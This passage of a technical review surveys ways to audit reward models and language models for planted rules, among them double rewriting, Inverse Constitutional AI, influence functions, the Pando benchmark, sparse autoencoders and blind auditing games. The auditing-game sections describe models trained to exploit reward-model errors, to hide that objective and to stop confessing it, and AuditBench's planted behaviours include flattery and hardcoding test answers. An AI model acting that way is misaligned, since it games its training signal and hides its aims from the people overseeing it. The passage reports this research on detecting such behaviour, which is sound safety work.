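- If the original lacks the attribute, add it and then remove it. The effect is score(added) − score(removed again).

The authors tested this on film reviews, using an existing reward model and an attribute that should have no effect, which was whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. Here are the scores for two of their reviews:

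| Original review | Original | After one rewrite | After two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, typos in 30% of words | −7.6 | −5.6 (consonant) | −5.6 (vowel) |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 (vowel) | −5.1 (consonant) |

Comparing the two originals gives −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4, as if the reward model heavily penalized initial vowels. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −2.0 for the first review and 0 for the second, an average of −1.0. The first rewrite removed the typos along with the vowel. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05, because neither version has typos.

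The full experiment had the same pattern. As more typos were added, the first two methods gave increasingly negative estimates of the effect, while double rewriting stayed near zero. A second test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. Length should have little effect on such a classifier, and double rewriting again gave a stable estimate near zero.

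The correction relies on two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and their effect on the score must simply add to the attribute's effect. Lists probably violate the first. Suppose that a plain response scores 2.0 and a list earns a planted bonus of 1 point. The rewriter's general polishing adds 0.5, and the loss of connecting words in the list version costs 0.3:

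| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original, plain | 2.0 |
| Rewritten as a list | 2.0 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.2 |
| Rewritten as plain text again | 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5 |

A single rewrite gives an effect of 3.2 − 2.0 = 1.2, and double rewriting gives 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7. Double rewriting removes the effect of polishing but not the effect of the connecting words, because one rewrite deletes them and the other adds them back. Its estimate is further from the true bonus in this case because the two errors in the single rewrite partly cancelled.

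A planted-rule test can avoid this problem by subtracting the clean model's effects from the planted model's. If the bonus is in code, the clean model scores these three texts 2.0, 2.2 and 2.5, so its single-rewrite effect is 0.2 and its double-rewrite effect is −0.3. Subtracting these from the planted model's effects gives exactly 1 both times. An auditor of a real reward model has no clean model to compare it with, so experimenters should also report how well a tool does with the planted model alone.

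Planting bonuses of, say, 0.5, 1 and 2 points would test whether the method in *RATE* can recover a known nonzero effect, which the paper's own experiments don't show. In both experiments above, the expected answer was zero, so a method that always returned zero would have passed. A third experiment measured the effect of helpfulness, which should be positive. Double rewriting gave a fairly constant estimate as the data changed, but the true size of the effect was unknown.

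On existing reward models, *RATE* found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses did. *RATE* suggests that much of the reported "length bias" may come from how people measured it. This can't fully explain the bias in newer models, since Fein and colleagues still found a length bias in 2026.

Wang and colleagues define bias strength using rewrites on both sides of each pair, but to save money they used the original response as the version without the attribute. This leaves their estimates open to the single-rewrite error, although they told the rewriters to leave existing mistakes alone, which should reduce it. The shortcut also assumes that the originals lack the attribute, but 33% of them already had one candidate attribute. If adding it again changes nothing in those responses, the measured strength would be about two-thirds of the true strength.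 The method of He and colleagues guards against some of these errors by adding a behaviour to one response and removing it from another.

### Recovering rules from preference data

Other methods look for rules in preference data without rewriting any responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) try to compress a set of choices into a short list of principles in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. A language model reads each pair of responses and the choice someone made between them, then proposes principles that might explain the choice. The method merges similar principles, checks how often each one agrees with the choices, and keeps the best five. A language model then uses only these five to choose between the responses, and the score is the share of the original choices it reproduces.

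The authors tested this on three small datasets with planted preferences. Each had three rules and ten pairs for each rule. The table gives average agreement over six runs:

| Planted preferences | Without principles | With recovered principles |
|---|---|---|
| Cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon over raspberry | 38% | 87% |
| True, helpful and polite answers | 100% | 92% |
| False, unhelpful and rude answers | 0% | 84% |

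The second row can't show whether the method works, because the language model chose correctly every time without any principles. The third row is more convincing, because the principles had to change the choices the model would otherwise make. But all three scores come from the same 30 pairs that the method used to find the principles.

For the dataset in the first row, the paper gives the planted rule as green over blue, but the best list of principles favoured blue, along with cats and lemon. If green had won all ten colour pairs, principles favouring blue should have got those pairs wrong, which would limit agreement to 20 out of 30. The best run agreed on 29. The most likely explanation is that blue won in the data and the paper's description has the colours reversed. If so, anyone who graded the principles against the printed rule would have marked a correct answer wrong.

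The data also leave some of the rules ambiguous. All ten pairs about truthfulness asked for the capital of the United States. One of the recovered principles was to choose incorrect details about the US capital, and it explains those pairs as well as the broader rule of choosing false answers.

In an ablation experiment, Findeis and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time. When they chose principles at random instead of testing them against the data, agreement on the first dataset fell from 87% to 52%, about what guessing would give. Proposing the right principle was of little use without a reliable way to select it, and the recall test by Wang and colleagues did not include selection.

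### Explaining the data and explaining the model

Findeis and colleagues warn that a principle can reproduce people's choices without being the reason for them. A reward model trained on those choices also may not learn every pattern in them. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for features that distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. In the safety section, the odds of being chosen were 161 times as high for responses with an apologetic refusal. The paper describes its findings as known reward model biases, but this part of the study didn't test a reward model, so it shows only what a model could learn from such data.

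Findeis and colleagues tested the principle "choose the numbered list" on three sets of human preferences, and it matched between 62% and 73% of the choices to which it applied. But Skywork-V2-8B showed no general preference for lists across varied prompts. The model was trained on different data, so the results don't conflict, but guessing its preference from those datasets would have given the wrong answer. A model can also have preferences that its training comparisons don't explain, such as the values that Christian and colleagues traced to the underlying language models.

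Experimenters can use a method for explaining data as a black-box tool for reward models. They let the model with the planted rule choose the winner of each pair, then search those choices for rules. The rules they find describe the model's behaviour on those pairs, but they are only correlations. Experimenters would need counterfactual pairs to distinguish a rule about lists from a rule about length.

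Influence functions connect the data to the model by estimating how each training example affected what the model learned. They use gradients, so they are white-box tools, and they also need the training data. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, calculate the influence of a training pair i as

influence(i) = −(slope of validation loss) · H⁻¹ · (slope of loss on pair i),

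where the slopes are with respect to the model's weights and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would make the model worse on the validation set, a separate set of trusted comparisons.

One study planted two biases, each in a set of 15,000 human comparisons. It changed 6.56% of the labels in one set to favour longer responses, and 4.17% in the other to favour flattering or overly agreeable ones. The study then trained a reward model on each set and used influence scores to look for the changed labels. A changed pair had a higher score than an unchanged one 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for flattery, where guessing would give 50%. Simpler statistical detectors reached about 60%.

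The list of suspects can be unreliable even when the method has an 80% chance of ranking a changed pair above an unchanged one, because so few labels were changed. If the influence scores of changed and unchanged pairs follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold is set to catch half of the changed pairs, only 23% of the flagged pairs will have been changed. The method was also applied to the original labels, where nothing had been planted, and human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

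These results depend on knowing which bias to look for. The search for the length bias used a validation set built so that the better response was also short. The 80% fell to 62% when the comparisons came from a different dataset. The method also returns a list of training pairs, which someone still has to read to work out what they have in common.

In a second experiment, Min and colleagues came closer to recovering the exact form of a rule. They simulated an expert and a non-expert who both judged responses by a weighted sum of ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but used different weights. They used influence scores to find which of the non-expert's choices conflicted most with the expert's, and then to adjust the non-expert's weights. Agreement between the two rose by 15.8 percentage points. However, the method was given all four ratings for every response, so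 it only had to estimate their weights.

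## Finding planted rules from inside the model

Unlike influence functions, most white-box tools look for the rule in the trained network itself. Even if such a tool finds a planted rule, an auditor who saw only inputs and outputs might have found it too. *Pando* measures how much these tools add to what an auditor could learn without them. It tests language models that answer yes or no, not reward models.

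### How Pando works

Each model makes one of three decisions: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates a policy. The input has ten fields. For cars, five fields have two values each (brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition) and five are numbers (year, horsepower, miles per gallon, seats and price). The planted rule is a random decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A tree of depth 1 might accept any car that gets at most 32 miles per gallon. Every path through a tree of depth 4 tests all four of its fields, so the tree has 16 endpoints, each marked yes or no.

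Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, was fine-tuned on 100,000 examples of each tree. Training used about 1,000 phrasings and testing used a new one, so that the models couldn't rely on the wording. A third of the models learned only to answer. Another third learned to add a true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off". The rest learned to answer correctly but add a false reason, taken from a different tree that shared no fields with the real one. There were 720 models in all, 20 for each combination of depth, scenario and type of explanation.

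Two other language models act as the auditor. GPT-5.1 reads ten random inputs, the planted model's answers to them, and one tool's output on the same inputs, then writes a rule. GPT-4.1 applies this rule to 90 other inputs to predict the planted model's answers. Accuracy is the share it predicts correctly. Only the tool output varies between tests.

### A limit on what internal access can add

If a model explains its rule honestly, an auditor can learn the rule by asking. A study that lets auditors both question a model and look inside it may therefore credit a white-box tool with something the auditors learned by asking. The paper calls this the elicitation confounder and proves a bound on how much a white-box tool can really add.

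Let D be the ten inputs with their answers, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the highest accuracy that any auditor could reach with the information in brackets. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The term I is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the new answer for someone who already has the ten answers, the explanation and the new input. If the explanation states the whole rule, nothing is left to learn, so both I and the possible gain are zero.

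The proof starts with an auditor who believes the answer is yes with probability q and guesses the more likely answer. The auditor expects to be right with probability ½ + |q − ½|. The tool's output changes q, and accuracy can't rise by more than the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality limits that average to the square root of half the information.

The bound rules out a useful gain only when the tool adds almost no information. A gain of 5 percentage points requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats of information, and a fair coin flip contains 0.69 nats. The bound also applies only to ideal auditors. A real auditor may overlook something in the ten answers, and a tool can help by pointing it out even if it adds no information.

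### Gradients and relevance patching

The gradient method starts from the difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no". For each token in the input, it calculates how fast this difference would change if the numbers representing the token changed slightly. This gives each token a vector of slopes, and *Pando* scores a field by adding up the lengths of its tokens' vectors. A length is never negative, so the total measures how sensitive the answer is to a field but not whether the field pushes it towards yes or no.

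A slope describes only the effect of very small changes, so it is unreliable where the network's response is curved. Activation patching avoids this problem by running the model on one input, replacing an internal activation with its value from another input, and recording how the output changes. It needs a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates the same effect for all components at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the output's slope with respect to that activation.

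*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which replaces the slope used in attribution patching with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the output among the parts of the network that produced it. The two methods give different results for a GELU, a common component that multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. When x is −0.75, the output is −0.17 and the slope is only 0.001. Replacing x with 0 would raise the output by 0.17, but attribution patching predicts almost no change. Relevance patching treats Φ(x) as a constant, here 0.227, and predicts a rise of 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.17.

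The prediction is exact here because the new value is zero. If the new value were 1, the output would rise by 1.01 and relevance patching would predict a rise of 0.40, which is too low but much closer than a prediction of almost no change. Relevance patching also treats attention weights and the divisors in normalization layers as constants.

Both estimates were compared with activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences about who gave an object to whom. For the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for relevance patching and 0.006 for attribution patching. This shows that relevance patching is a good substitute for the slower activation patching on one task, but not that either estimate finds planted rules. *Pando* tests whether the modified slopes can find them without patching in a second input.

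### What the tools added

The table gives accuracy in percent. The logit lens converts the internal state at each layer into the words the model would predict from it. Circuit tracing maps how internal features influence each other between the input and the answer. The model's own explanation is the text it wrote to continue a reply that began with its answer and "because".

| Added to the ten answers | Models without explanations | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
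|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Reading a true explanation helped more than any white-box tool, and reading a false one was worse than having no extra information. Of those tools, only gradients and relevance patching helped consistently. The 90% confidence intervals are about 2 points either way, so the 4.7-point gain from relevance patching is fairly clear, but the small differences between the logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and no tool are not clear.

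The gains were larger for naming the right fields, measured by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Without explanations, F1 was 78.4% for relevance patching, 73.6% for gradients and 61.6% for the ten answers alone. The other white-box tools scored between 60% and 63%.

Knowing the fields is often not enough to predict the answers. One auditor named two of the three fields in a tree and no wrong ones, for an F1 of 80%, but its rule predicted only 75% of the new answers. At depth 4, relevance patching improved F1 by 22.7 points but accuracy by only 3.6, since ten examples can't cover 16 endpoints or pin down the numerical thresholds. The tool was much better at revealing features than the exact form of the rule. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues report a related gap between a tool finding evidence and an auditor drawing the right conclusion from it.

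The accuracy gains are less impressive when compared with the results of a simple program the authors wrote. It samples 200,000 decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten answers, and takes a majority vote. Without using the model's internals, it reached 77.1% accuracy for models without explanations and 78.5% for models with false ones, the latter about the same as relevance patching. The program had an advantage because it was designed for rules that are decision trees. Still, relevance patching may have improved accuracy partly by making up for GPT-5.1's imperfect use of the ten answers. This is less likely to explain the gain in naming fields, because the program's F1 was only 68.0% for models without explanations.

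The auditors also couldn't choose their inputs. If they could, changing one field at a time would often reveal which fields matter without internal access. Relevance patching had its largest advantage, about 10 points, with only three answers instead of ten, and the advantage shrank as the number of answers grew. The paper suggests letting auditors choose their queries as a next step.

An AI agent, Claude Code, also spent about 25 hours trying to improve the auditor. After 78 experiments, it had gained 1 to 2 points over relevance patching, mostly by presenting the same information better. Its attempts to use sparse autoencoders, attention weights and other internal signals didn't help.

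### Why most of the tools added so little

To find out what the tools were measuring, the authors analysed 80 of the car models. Each tool gave every field a score on every input. The authors then calculated how much of the variation in these scores depended on which field it was, how much more they could explain by adding the field's value, and how much more by adding whether the planted rule used the field. The table covers the five fields with two possible values:

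| Tool | Which field it is | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, favouring rare features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

If a tool gives condition a score of 10 and colour a score of 2 in every model, nearly all the variation in its scores comes from the field, and the scores are useless for finding the rule. The logit lens came closest to this. A model has to represent a car's colour to read the description, whether or not its rule uses colour. A probe has the same problem when it detects lists in a reward model that doesn't reward them. Gradients avoid this problem because they measure how much the answer changes when a field changes, rather than whether the field is present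 in the activations.

Another measure was how often a tool scored a field higher when the rule used it than when it didn't. Across all ten fields, relevance patching averaged 90% and gradients averaged 85%. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoders averaged 50% or 51%, about the same as guessing.

Even relevance patching can mislead on a single input. In the model that accepted cars with at most 32 miles per gallon, fuel economy scored 43.1 for one rejected car, ahead of horsepower at 17.0. For an accepted car with 30 miles per gallon, fuel economy scored 2.5, below price at 6.5. Averaging over the ten inputs correctly ranked fuel economy first, at 20.7, with the next field at 9.8.

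The result for sparse autoencoders needs more caution. The authors scored a field by looking for autoencoder features whose automatically generated descriptions mentioned it. When they ranked features by gradient, the descriptions almost never mentioned any of the fields. But this method would miss a feature that mattered if its description was vague or wrong. The autoencoders also came from the original Gemma model, before fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows that this combination of autoencoder, labels and matching failed, but not which part was responsible.

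### Sparse autoencoders when the true features are known

Toy models avoid the problem of labels because researchers create the features themselves and know which ones an autoencoder should find. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that packs many features into fewer dimensions. The autoencoder has to recover the features from the packed activations alone.

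In one of their examples, three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension, but the other two share one in opposite directions, so the network stores 0.5 and 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. The autoencoder recovers 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which is the strongest, now looks weaker than the first, and the third has disappeared. No other method could do better from these activations alone, because true values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activations.

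If only one of the features is active at a time, nothing cancels and the recovery is exact. The paper proves that an autoencoder with the lowest possible error can recover all the features when they are extremely sparse (each is almost always zero). Otherwise, the lowest error doesn't guarantee recovery. The autoencoder might fail to recover a planted preference for lists, for example, if its feature shared a direction with another that was often active in the same responses.

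An autoencoder can also seem to recover a feature that it never detects. Researchers often count a feature as recovered if its direction is close enough to one in the autoencoder, ignoring the sign. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this criterion on a toy network that represented 22 features in eight dimensions. A well-trained autoencoder matched all 22 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, where 1 means identical directions. But two of the matches, both with similarities above 0.999, never activated in 500 inputs that contained the true feature, so removing them had no effect.

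In both cases, two true features pointed in opposite directions along the same line, and the autoencoder had learned one feature for the line. The autoencoder's features can't have negative activations, so the learned feature activated for one true feature and never for the other. Ignoring the sign made it look like a perfect match for both. The learned feature couldn't be used to detect the second true feature, but it strongly affected that feature when Bal forced the activation to be negative.

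In a second autoencoder, which Bal deliberately made worse, 3 of the 18 recovered features never activated. The abstract gives a much higher figure, up to 77% of the features that passed the similarity test. That figure comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 matches never activated, but most of those matches can't have passed the test, because the recovery rate in that run was only 11%. The same settings later recovered 18 of 22 features, so the exact numbers vary a lot between runs. The explanation for the two inert matches is more reliable, since the opposite directions are visible in the network's weights.

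In the list model, a feature with a plausible direction or name should count as recovering the planted rule only after experimenters have shown that removing it shrinks the list bonus.

### Probes for a known reward

In an earlier experiment, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues looked for a known reward inside the language models trained on it (*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, 2023). They used a published list of words that people had rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). The reward for a text was the sum of its words' ratings divided by 5, limited to between −10 and +10. They trained three small language models to earn this reward, then ran sparse autoencoders on the five layers that had changed most and trained a probe on the autoencoders' output.

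Kendall's tau measures how closely the probe's ranking of individual words matched the ranking by true ratings. It is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.023, 0.042 and 0.093 for the three models, and only the last was statistically significant. A tau of 0.093 means the probe put about 55% of word pairs in the right order. The probe was much better at telling positive words from negative ones, getting the sign right for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative words.

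These results are hard to reconcile. If half the words were positive and half negative, getting so many signs right would give a tau of about 0.3 even if the order within each group were random. The results could be consistent if one sign was much rarer, or if the two tests used different words.

The researchers also gave the probe the sign of each word's known rating during training. Its target was the distance between the model's activations for that word and for a neutral word, made positive or negative to match the rating. They used similar labels for models trained to be either helpful or toxic, where probes were at least 99.8% accurate. Their baseline was a probe with random weights. A better baseline would have been the same probe trained on each language model before fine-tuning, because a model can probably tell polite text from toxic text without being rewarded for it.

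Marks and colleagues tested some features causally by switching off autoencoder features that GPT-4 had classified as related to the reward. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. These features were at most a small part of what the models had learned.

### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Researchers working on image classifiers had already planted rules to test white-box tools. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a model had learned its rule, they added the planted signal to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted the rule as learned if this moved more than 85% of the images to the target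 class, and a model as clean if it moved fewer than 10% for every signal and class.

Attribution maps often highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they did so in clean models too. The researchers scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. For a dog-breed classifier, simple gradient maps scored 0.71 in the planted model and 0.76 in the clean one, so a highlighted tag revealed very little about whether the model relied on it. All the attribution methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

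The tools were least useful when the user didn't know what to look for. A map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and an attribution can't highlight a list that isn't in the response. The researchers asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a model. Among people who hadn't been told about possible shortcuts, the median rating for models with planted rules was 3 with any of the three types of explanation and 4 without one. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the models.

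Among people who had been told, only those using concept activation gave a median of 2. This method measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, so it works only if someone thinks of the right concept. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a trigger that causes a particular wrong answer, such as a smiley that makes the model label an image as a bullfrog. They tested how well 16 attribution methods highlighted the trigger in images that contained one. Most struggled to do better than an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in an image without using the model.

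They also tested methods that generate new images to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. These methods don't need examples of the trigger and were more useful for finding the trojans, though far from reliable. The equivalent for a reward model is a search for text with unusually high scores, like the token search by Christian and colleagues.

Four of the trojans were triggered by ordinary objects, such as a fork that made the model classify an image as a cicada. These trojans worked on only 31% to 43% of test images, compared with 82% to 100% for the others. Failing to find one of them should count less against a tool, because the model usually didn't follow the planted rule.

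### Running Pando's design on a reward model

The gradient calculation would need little change, because a reward model already returns one number, which can replace the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no". Relevance patching can start from the same number. Sparse autoencoders would have to be trained on the reward model's activations.

The planted rule would need more work because *Pando* trains its models to base the whole answer on the tree, while a reward model also has to judge everything else about a response. Each endpoint of the tree could add its own number of points to the clean model's score, just as a list adds 1 point in the running example. An attribution method would then show the clean model's preferences as well as the planted rule. As with rewriting, experimenters could compare the planted model's result with the clean model's, but should also report the planted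 model's result alone.

The ten fields could become ten attributes of a response, such as a list, bold type or an opening greeting. In *Pando*, each field occupies known words in the input, so its token scores are easy to add up. The same is true of a greeting, but length and tone are spread over the whole response and have no tokens of their own. To compare tools on these attributes, experimenters would need to decide in advance how to turn token scores into attribute scores.

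Scores also contain more information than yes-or-no answers. If each of the ten attributes adds a fixed number of points to otherwise identical responses, the only unknowns are the ten bonuses and the base score. The scores of 11 well-chosen responses are then enough to calculate all 11 unknowns exactly, so a white-box tool would have nothing to add.

Using different responses makes the test harder. If their clean scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing five responses with a list and five without estimates the list bonus with a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a 1-point bonus would be easy to miss. Experimenters could also reveal only which of two responses scored higher. The bound applies directly to this version, with X as a new pair of responses and Y as the model's choice between them. A test of predicted scores would need a different bound, because this one covers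 only answers with two possible values.

A reward model that returns only a number gives no explanation of its scores, so experimenters couldn't compare true, false and missing explanations. They could instead give auditors an accurate written description of how the model was trained, a misleading one, or none. An auditor of a real reward model might well have such a document.

The most important change would be to let black-box auditors choose their queries, so they can use counterfactual pairs. White-box tools should have to beat these auditors with the same number of queries.

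## Full audits of models with planted behaviours

In *Pando*, the auditor reads one tool's output and writes down a rule. An investigator of a real model also has to choose what to test and decide which results matter, and may overlook a correct hint or fail to test it properly. Suppose a sparse autoencoder reports 50 active features for the list model, and one of them is "bulleted lists". The investigator has to notice it among the other 49, guess that the model rewards lists rather than merely representing them, and check the guess on counterfactual pairs. If the right feature appears for 80% of planted models, the investigator notices it half of the time, and half of those leads get a proper test, the audit succeeds for only 20% of the models. Following up the other features also takes time away from editing responses, so the tool could make the audit worse.

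Researchers therefore also test whole investigations, in which people or AI agents look for a planted behaviour without knowing what it is. So far they have done this with language models, not reward models.

### A language model that exploits a simulated reward model

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a blind audit of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. The model with the planted objective was a policy, the model that writes responses and learns from a reward model's scores. The reward model was only simulated, and nobody audited it.

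The researchers first trained the policy on invented articles, abstracts and memos about a fictional Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 errors in reward models, such as favouring chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong and penalising advice to see a doctor. They then trained the policy to exploit 47 of these errors, using example responses and then reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that made them. One of the 47 was giving very low scores to responses that admit to flaws in reward training, so exploiting it taught the policy to hide its objective.

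The other five errors served as a manipulation check. They appeared in the documents, but the later training never rewarded them. The policy still exploited them much more often after that training than before it, which a policy that had learned 47 separate habits would have no reason to do. The effect was much weaker when the researchers left out the documents.

They also tested errors that appeared in neither stage of training. In one example, the prompt contained several news articles and a question about one on solar panels. Another article reported that reward models had recently been found to favour code blocks, and the policy put a needless code block in its answer. To rule out general suggestibility, the researchers took the rate at which the policy adopted reported reward model preferences and subtracted the rate for preferences attributed to others, such as mathematicians and academic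 reviewers. The difference was near zero before the policy was trained to exploit errors, and rose during that training.

### How four teams investigated it

Four teams who knew nothing about the planting had about three days to audit the model. They had to explain why it ended poems with a stanza about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. This habit was one of the five held-out errors, so the training data contained no demonstrations of it. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to the model's knowledge of reward model errors and identify more than 90% of those errors.

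Three teams had the training data, including a sample of 4.5 million text sequences. About 450 of these contained the planted documents, and finding them was the decisive step.

| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Total working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | A feature that activated on the planted documents | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Odd behaviours, forced openings, then a similar feature | 31 |
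| 3 | Weights and data, no autoencoders | Forced openings and keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Chat access only | Did not find the objective | More than 70 |

A researcher on Team 1 entered the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the features active at the full stop. The researcher had to go through almost 200 features to reach the relevant one.

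Team 2 started by chatting with the model and noting strange behaviours. They found a feature that activated when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film. A related feature led them to "hidden scratchpad" tags that the organisers had left in the training data by mistake. The team used such tags in prefill attacks, which force a reply to begin with chosen words. Finally, they put the behaviours they had found into one prompt. The eighth most active feature on that prompt concerned reward model errors.

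Team 3 also used prefill attacks. It started the model's replies with a private note about what the model should remember not to mention, then sampled hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and the Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when it found the planted documents through a fictional name they happened to reuse.

Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. The task was possible with chat access alone because the model would describe the errors if asked about the Oxford study by name, but the team never learned the name.

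The teams' times are a poor guide to which technique is best, because the teams differed in size and experience. Teams 1 and 2 also started as one team. A member in New York found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the Californian members were awake, so the organisers split the team to let the others continue. Team 1's time is therefore the fastest result from a larger group.

### What interpretability contributed

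After the game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried semantic search, in which a small separate model ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. When they used Team 1's sentence as the query, a planted document ranked 20th. This search does not use the audited model, so Team 1's success is weak evidence that the autoencoder revealed anything hidden in that model. The feature may have activated simply because the sentence and the documents are both about strange behaviour by AI systems.

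Autoencoders did better when the input was an example of the behaviour, such as a conversation with a chocolate-filled recipe. Semantic search usually failed on these examples, but the relevant autoencoder features still ranked highly. The researchers also looked at the token that marks the start of the model's reply. In 100 ordinary conversations, 83 features were active on this token more than 90% of the time, few enough for an auditor to read through fairly quickly. Two of them concerned reward model errors. However, the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and their autoencoder, trained after the game, had learned clearer features.

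All three successful teams relied on documents that described the objective. A reward model trained on slanted comparisons would have no such documents. Its auditors could search the comparisons for patterns, but they would find no written description of the model's bias towards lists.

AI agents have since repeated the investigation. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) found that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to success. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes another test on the same model. A natural language autoencoder has two networks, one trained to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from the description. MindStudio's *Anthropic's NLA Auditor Experiment* reports that the auditor found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time with this tool and less than 3% without it. The descriptions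 can contain unsupported claims, which *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tries to reduce with further training.

### The open replication

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. They used the same documents but replaced the reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses. The better response in each pair was the one that exploited more errors. This model also exploited the five held-out errors. A model trained only on high-scoring examples generalised less well, so the documents alone did not determine which objective the model learned.

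Black-box tools were less effective in the replication than in the original study. The original model revealed information about the errors in 1.2% of conversations when it wrote the user's messages as well as its own, and in 11.4% of samples when it continued a passage describing the assistant from outside. In the replication, both rates fell to nearly zero after the model was trained not to confess. The original model had less of this training for technical reasons, which may explain the difference.

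The replication also used an autoencoder that had never seen the planted documents. One of its 20 most active features activated on those documents and when the model exploited various errors, for example by adding unnecessary decimal places or recommending films. But in the original Llama model, this feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so a label based on ordinary text would probably not have mentioned reward models. The authors ran no blind audit and don't know whether the feature would have helped in one.

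### AuditBench

One model with a planted behaviour is too few to compare tools reliably. *AuditBench* has 56, four for each of 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B with either conversations or documents, then used one of two kinds of training to teach the model not to confess it. The behaviours include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing programs that appear to work only because they contain the test answers.

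A confession is a response in which the model states its planted behaviour. Before being trained not to confess, models whose behaviours were planted with documents confessed in about 51% of tests, and those whose behaviours were planted with conversations confessed in about 9%. One training method was supervised fine-tuning on transcripts with the confessions edited out. The other, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples to avoid, and was more effective.

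The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The authors ran 16 audits for each combination of model and configuration.

| Added to chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
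| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. With scaffolding, another language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and runs them all in one call, so the agent doesn't have to invent them. Petri is an automated auditor that holds conversations based on stock scenarios. Honesty steering shifts the model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers.

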